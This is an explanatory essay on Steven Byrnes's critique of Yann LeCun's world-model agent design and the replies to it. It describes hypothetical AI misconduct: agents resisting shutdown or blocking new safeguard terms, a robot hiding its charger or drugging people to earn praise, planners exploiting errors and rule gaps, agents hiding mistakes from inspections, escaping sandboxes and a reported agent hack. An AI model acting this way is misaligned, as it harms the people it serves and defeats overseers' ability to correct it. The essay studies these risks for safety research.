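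Byrnes objects that the obvious penalties for unfamiliar plans would impair learning and invention, and the last row of the table shows a small example of this, although he also sees "a kernel of a promising research direction" in them. In LeCun's design, such a penalty would also counteract the curiosity term, which lowers the cost of new situations. Even if developers switched curiosity off after training, an agent asked to invent a better solar cell would still have to consider plans unlike any in its records.

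Checking a plan against its own prediction partly avoids this objection, because it penalises inconsistency, not novelty. But the network that does the checking also learned from familiar data, so it may misread a new plan that would work.

### Distance to a goal image, and social drives

Most of these experiments concern errors in the world model, while Byrnes's frozen network would be an error in the cost. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* minimises

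$$\lVert P(a_{1:T}; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

the distance between the state $P$ that the model predicts after $T$ actions and the state $z_g$ encoded from a goal image. ($s$ is the arm's position and $z$ the encoded camera image.) The formula has no term for safety or for people. With it, robot arms in two laboratories reached a target every time, grasped a cup in 65% of trials and moved a cup to a new place in 80%.

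Jia and colleagues tested the same robot model in a simulated kitchen. The distance that the planner used as its cost separated success from failure almost perfectly when applied to real outcomes, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.38 when applied to the model's predictions. The cost was a good measure of success, but the planner was applying it to bad predictions.

An agent can discover a bad prediction by acting on it. If its plan leaves it on the wrong side of the wall, it can see that in the next camera image and plan again. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), when the agent planned only once, its success rate with a small search fell from 89.6% to 61.8% in the maze and from 36.1% to 12.5% in block pushing. Replanning comes too late if the first mistake is spilling hot tea on someone, but it keeps many errors from accumulating.

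It would not correct an error in the intrinsic cost. If the frozen network assigns a very low cost to a strange texture in a film, it will do so both when the agent imagines the film and when the agent watches it. The closest precedent is work on language models from 2023, in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that training too hard against a learned model of human preferences eventually makes the results worse by the standard that the preference model was meant to represent.

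None of the planners described here has a drive for company, praise or other people's joy, so their results do not show how such a drive would generalise. The nearest equivalent is the failure classifier of Seo and colleagues, but its task was easier because people can agree on whether a block has fallen.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a capable agent would seek power. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, a plan lasted 25 actions, and the tasks contained no people who might switch the agent off. When a planner exploited an error, it usually missed the goal. Byrnes's scenario requires a world model accurate enough to outmanoeuvre people and a cost function that is still badly wrong, whereas these planners mostly had inaccurate world models and roughly correct cost functions.

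## What have LeCun and others answered, and can the design be repaired?

LeCun has published no known reply to Byrnes, and he did not join the discussion under the post, where Byrnes had invited him to correct the reconstruction. But he has defended the idea behind his cost function since before the 2022 paper, and several of his arguments are directly relevant to Byrnes's.

### Why LeCun isn't worried

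The oldest part of LeCun's case is about motives. In a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. They said that people seek power because evolution shaped them that way, and that a machine would do so only if someone built the drive in.

In the Facebook debate that followed, Stuart Russell objected that a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off even if it had no desire for power, an example Byrnes later borrowed. LeCun answered that the robot's reason to protect itself ends once it has delivered the coffee. He added that competent designers would include safeguard terms in the objective and keep a way to add more when the robot did something unforeseen.

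The first answer works for a robot with a single errand, but LeCun's 2022 agent has hunger and pain terms that it can never finish satisfying. The second leaves open Byrnes's question of what the safeguard terms should be. Adding terms later would help, but it seems to conflict with the 2022 paper's rule that nothing outside the agent may modify the intrinsic cost. If the designers exempt themselves from that rule, a capable planner may anticipate the next added term and have a reason to prevent it.

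By 2025 LeCun was naming specific guardrails. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, had suggested giving AI something like a mother's instincts. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own plan, in which a system can act only to serve the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. The two main guardrails would be "submission to humans" and empathy, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compared the guardrails to animal instincts and said that the drive to look after one's own young also leads people to look after the young of other species.

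That example also supports Byrnes's argument. A drive that evolved for babies also responds to puppies, a mistake that is harmless but that nobody selected. "Submission to humans" improves on the 2022 list, which had no term for obedience, and a good version of it would penalize drugging people without their consent. Someone would still have to write code that determines which humans the agent obeys and whether an order counts if the agent tricked them into giving it.

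In the autumn of 2026 the argument turned to real incidents. Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports a Fortune interview in which LeCun discussed several, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such software. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. This is a fair defence of the agents' motives, but it also describes Byrnes's worry quite well, since he expects trouble from agents that pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted. Hinton draws the same conclusion in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, where he warns that an AI may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people.

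Better sandboxes would address the last of three conditions that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, considers necessary for serious harm: a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow the system to act (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). Bengio wants sandboxes and monitoring too, but he thinks it "almost certain" that some AIs will get past them, perhaps by persuading a person to help, if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved.

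In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity, and argued that no superhuman AI will suddenly appear because progress comes gradually and in many fields. The point about present systems suggests that the danger isn't immediate, but it doesn't answer an argument about what happens if his own research succeeds. LeCun expects it to succeed. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about his MIT lecture, notes his view that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent.

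LeCun made his most careful statement on guardrails the same day in Seoul. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), he said that objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before they act, and that building this is not simple but engineering can solve it. This is more modest than his claim in the MIT lecture that the design would make AI safe and steerable.

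### What "safe by construction" guarantees

LeCun has made a stronger claim elsewhere. According to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a conference session, he expects built-in guardrails to make future systems safe by construction, with a risk level similar to that of aeroplanes.

In Seoul, LeCun asked how anyone can make sure that a system behaves in ways that are "proper or safe" if it cannot foresee the consequences of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He has a point, because a planner that tests every plan against a rule before acting is easier to constrain than a chatbot that produces one word after another. But the planner applies the rule to predicted states, so a plan can pass the test and still harm people if the prediction is wrong.

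The gap between the two can be worked out for a simple guardrail. Suppose the tea robot must keep its wheels at least $m$ centimetres from the child's hand. At each step $t$ of a plan, the planner computes a distance $\hat d_t$ from its predicted state and rejects the plan if $\hat d_t < m$. Let $p$ be the largest error in the predicted distance that comes from mispredicting where the hand and wheels will be, and $q$ the largest error in the code that measures distance from a latent state. The true distance $d_t$ then satisfies

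$$d_t \;\ge\; \hat d_t - p - q \;\ge\; m - p - q.$$

The construction guarantees only that $\hat d_t \ge m$. The child is safe if $m$ is larger than $p + q$. With invented figures of 20 cm for the margin, 5 cm for the measuring error and 30 cm for how far the hand can end up from its predicted position, the guaranteed gap is $-15$ cm, so the hand could still hit the child. A margin of 40 cm would ensure a gap of 5 cm, but there might then be no permitted route across a small room, and the robot would need a safe way to stop and wait.

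Engineers build safety margins into aircraft in much this way, and LeCun's comparison is strongest here. But $p$ and $q$ have to hold for every plan the planner might choose. Bounding the average error isn't enough, because a search tends to find the exceptions. LeCun told the Seoul audience that nobody can accurately predict every real situation (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "차세대 AI는 실세계 이해해야…韓 연구 협력 확장"*), and he offers JEPA as a way to learn the parts that matter. That could shrink $p$ for hands and wheels, and engineers could measure by how much, but nobody knows how to measure $q$ for empathy or submission to humans, or what units to use.

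A correct rule can also leave the agent's motive in place. Suppose the family forbids the robot to move the charger, to stop it from hiding the charger behind the sofa. The robot moves the sofa in front of the charger instead. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. When a rule excludes the plan with the lowest cost, the planner takes the next one that the rule doesn't cover. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay that is fairly optimistic about rule-like motives, lists this among the worries that remain when an AI also has long-term goals, as LeCun's agent does by design.

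### Jet engines, self-driving cars and a new species

LeCun doesn't expect designers to get this right on the first attempt. When OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would try to solve alignment within four years, he replied on Twitter that nobody just "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets either, and that reliability comes from continuous refinement. In Seoul he went further and said that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

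Ivan Vendrov had taken a similar view in a LessWrong summary soon after the 2022 paper appeared, comparing the safety work that LeCun's design would require to the work on self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and debug each component by itself, but problems arise when the components interact in varied surroundings, and finding those problems takes huge and continuing investment in testing and redundancy. Vendrov also thought that whether a deployment ended in catastrophe would depend mostly on the safety measures around the agent and less on the agent itself. One fallback raised in the discussion was to test the agent in hostile simulations and have a supervising process switch it off if its plans looked suspicious.

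Byrnes disagreed with Vendrov about how much the agent's surroundings matter. He replied that the most important question is whether the agent is *trying* to bring about a catastrophe, and that this is also the best place to intervene. He thought it premature to call such intervention impossible, since designers choose the drives and the training environment and can invent other tricks.

In the epilogue of his post, Byrnes responds more directly to the engineering view. He imagines a reader objecting that LeCun wrote a vision paper, that every part of it is sketchy, and that discovering one part is harder than it looks is how research is supposed to go. Byrnes answers with an analogy in which someone publishes a vision for bioengineering a new intelligent species, with a few sentences on how to make it care about people. Following those sentences would probably produce something like a species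 of high-functioning sociopaths. Byrnes would not accept that the details could wait. He writes that this is the kind of problem "where we halt all other work on this ..." until someone has solved it.

He gives two reasons. First, the problem may have no solution, in which case the rest of the programme can only produce a recipe for something dangerous. Second, a solution may take a long time to find, even with trial and error. If the other parts are finished first, the world could have a public recipe for selfish, powerful AI and none for friendly AI.

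The jet-engine comparison depends on failures that engineers can see, survive and learn from. A jet engine can't hide a crack to pass inspection. LeCun's tea robot would be similar at first, and its makers would learn a lot from early models that spilled tea. The analogy weakens as the planner improves, because it will eventually be able to predict inspections. LeCun's belief in gradual progress is somewhat reassuring, since developers would have many versions to learn from. But even with gradual progress, an agent could start hiding its mistakes without its makers noticing.

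However, halting everything would also stop some capability work that helps people understand the safety problem, a drawback the epilogue omits. For example, researchers learned how planners exploit faulty world models by building small planners and watching them fail in mazes.

Byrnes's last complaint is that LeCun's public statements give a strong impression that he opposes people working on this problem at all. Byrnes asks him to say plainly if that is wrong. In Fortune, LeCun said that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with the risks of AI. His remark in Seoul that constraint checking takes serious engineering is closer to what Byrnes asked for, but it is still not an endorsement of people working on the problem.

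### Leventov's repairs

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, made the most detailed attempt to repair the design in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), published the same day as the post. H-JEPA is LeCun's hierarchical version of the JEPA, with separate layers for short and long plans.

Leventov's first addition is an "Altruism Controller", which tracks how much the social and selfish terms contribute to the agent's plans in each kind of situation and at each layer. Selfish terms can safely dominate small movements, since saving power while opening a cupboard harms nobody, but social terms should contribute more to plans for a whole day. When selfish terms contribute unusually much to a plan, the controller sends the plan to a higher layer for review, or has the configurator reset the actor so that it proposes something kinder.

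Leventov's module would catch the robot that hides its charger, because only hunger makes that plan score well. It would miss the robot that drugs the family, since that plan scores very high on joy, company and praise, and the controller would rate it as unusually altruistic. The module addresses Byrnes's smaller worry, that selfish drives may win, but assumes the larger one has been solved. Leventov admits that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, and points out that no other practical approach offers proof of safety either.

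He also doubts that a perfectly obedient robot is desirable, since it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. This objection counts against LeCun's "submission to humans" as much as against Byrnes.

Leventov suggests that agents reason from scientific models rather than intuitive guesses, and that people and AIs keep bringing their models into agreement. He calls these responses rather than solutions to the errors that a search finds in the critic. He also suggests addressing the frozen network's errors in unfamiliar situations by adding components to the critic, each trained to judge whether a plan shows the discipline of a field such as ethics, physics or psychology. He concedes that people disagree about these disciplines, and that the approach would turn AI development into something like the Manhattan Project. Byrnes set the disagreement aside by supposing that only the opinion of one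 person, Alice, mattered, and that she could recognize a well-reasoned plan. Even then, he did not know, "not even vaguely", what code to write.

Leventov replied three weeks later with a second article, which proposes training the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built from a language model. This proposal is concrete enough for a programmer to start on. Language models have learned from a great deal of human moral discussion, and one could label far more situations than paid workers could. The agent would have good examples to learn from, but it is meant to do more than the language model can, and the language model can't provide good examples beyond its own abilities. LeCun would also need some persuading, since he is skeptical of language models.

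A commenter on Byrnes's post had similarly hoped that GPT-4's moral reasoning offered an indirect way to extract human values from the brain. Byrnes replied that he knew of no way to derive a plausible version of the brain's own intrinsic cost from films or internet text. He was sceptical that anyone would find one, but asked to hear about it if they did.

Leventov also suggested that the world model should learn slowly. The agent's makers would update the model's upper layers together with the intrinsic cost, and only between versions of the agent. This would not help make the intrinsic cost measure the right thing to begin with.

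Interpreting the critic directly would be more powerful, because it could reveal what the agent wants. LeCun's design makes this somewhat easier. Byrnes says that even if the world model and the critic are each "a big mess of a trillion uninterpretable floating-point numbers", it matters that they are separate, and that programmers know where each one is and how it learns. They can also inspect a plan along with its predicted outcome and cost before the agent acts. One commenter warned against trusting the labels, since a critic may need a small world model of its own and planning may happen in parts not meant for it. Byrnes himself has called interpretation extraordinarily hard, if not impossible, in this kind of system, and harder still in others.

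### The brain as evidence that a solution exists

LeCun and Byrnes both take the brain as their model. Some people are kind, so some combination of inborn drives and upbringing must produce kindness in a learning, planning system. Byrnes often uses this argument himself. In the comments he guessed that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, perhaps a few thousand, and certainly not millions. Only a fraction of those lines would matter for AI, but nobody knows what the lines are.

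Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* uses Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" sets the goals for a "learning subsystem" that starts with little knowledge. The essay concludes that studying how the steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem may yield some of the best insights into alignment. For LeCun's design, this would mean looking to the brain for the intrinsic cost, which the 2022 paper does not specify.

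Byrnes calls the argument decent but far from airtight. People may need to grow up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed to become kind, and developers can't practically give an AI that childhood. People also aren't reliably kind, and human kindness has never been tested by the power that a superhuman AI might have. When a commenter asked why humans don't have an alignment problem, Byrnes answered that the question sets the standard to fit the result, because people judge human values by human values. He also wasn't sure what radically enhanced humans would do with every possible technology, if they didn't destroy each other first.

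He makes the argument more cautiously in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. If people can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.

### What Byrnes now thinks a cost function would need

Since 2023 Byrnes has widened the charge beyond LeCun. His April 2025 post on "The Era of Experience" was aimed at David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, who had proposed rewarding agents with a changeable mixture of real-world measurements and feedback from users. They had come from a different tradition and reached the same gap. In December he called for reward function design to become a research field in its own right. (A reward function does the same job as LeCun's intrinsic cost, with the sign reversed.)

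By July 2026, Byrnes was putting it more bluntly. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* argues that algorithms that choose actions by reinforcement learning or by search and planning would, if they work at all, tend to produce "ruthless, callous AGIs". An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a machine that can do whatever people can do with their minds. He exempts today's large language models because they get most of their ability from imitating human text.

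Byrnes and LeCun hold nearly opposite views on this point. LeCun considers language models hard to control, because users can talk them out of their rules and fine-tuning can't fully constrain them, so he proposes planning towards explicit objectives instead. Byrnes thinks such planning is the source of the danger, and that language models have stayed fairly tame because they imitate human text. Each may be right about the system he criticises. A readable objective helps only if it is a good one, and habits learned from human text don't guarantee that a language model will follow a rule.

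Byrnes has said that none of the arguments that such an agent would be ruthless is an airtight proof, and that a technical breakthrough, which he is looking for, could prevent ruthlessness. His work suggests that a workable cost function would have to respond to what the agent is thinking about, as human social instincts seem to, because scoring only its visible behaviour teaches it to avoid getting caught. Fixed code would then have to pick out the right thoughts among concepts that the agent had learned for itself, which is the symbol grounding problem again.

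Byrnes has concentrated on two human drives. One makes people feel better when someone they care about is happy. The other, which he calls Approval Reward, makes them feel good when they believe others think well of them. Approval Reward resembles the term for praise in LeCun's 2022 list, which an agent could satisfy by drugging people into praising it. But Approval Reward also affects people when nobody is watching, because they can feel proud or ashamed by imagining what someone they admire would think. An agent with that drive might be put off by a plan its family would hate, even if they would never find out about it. Byrnes has sketched how brain circuits could produce such a feeling, but he doesn't yet have a version he would trust in a powerful AI.
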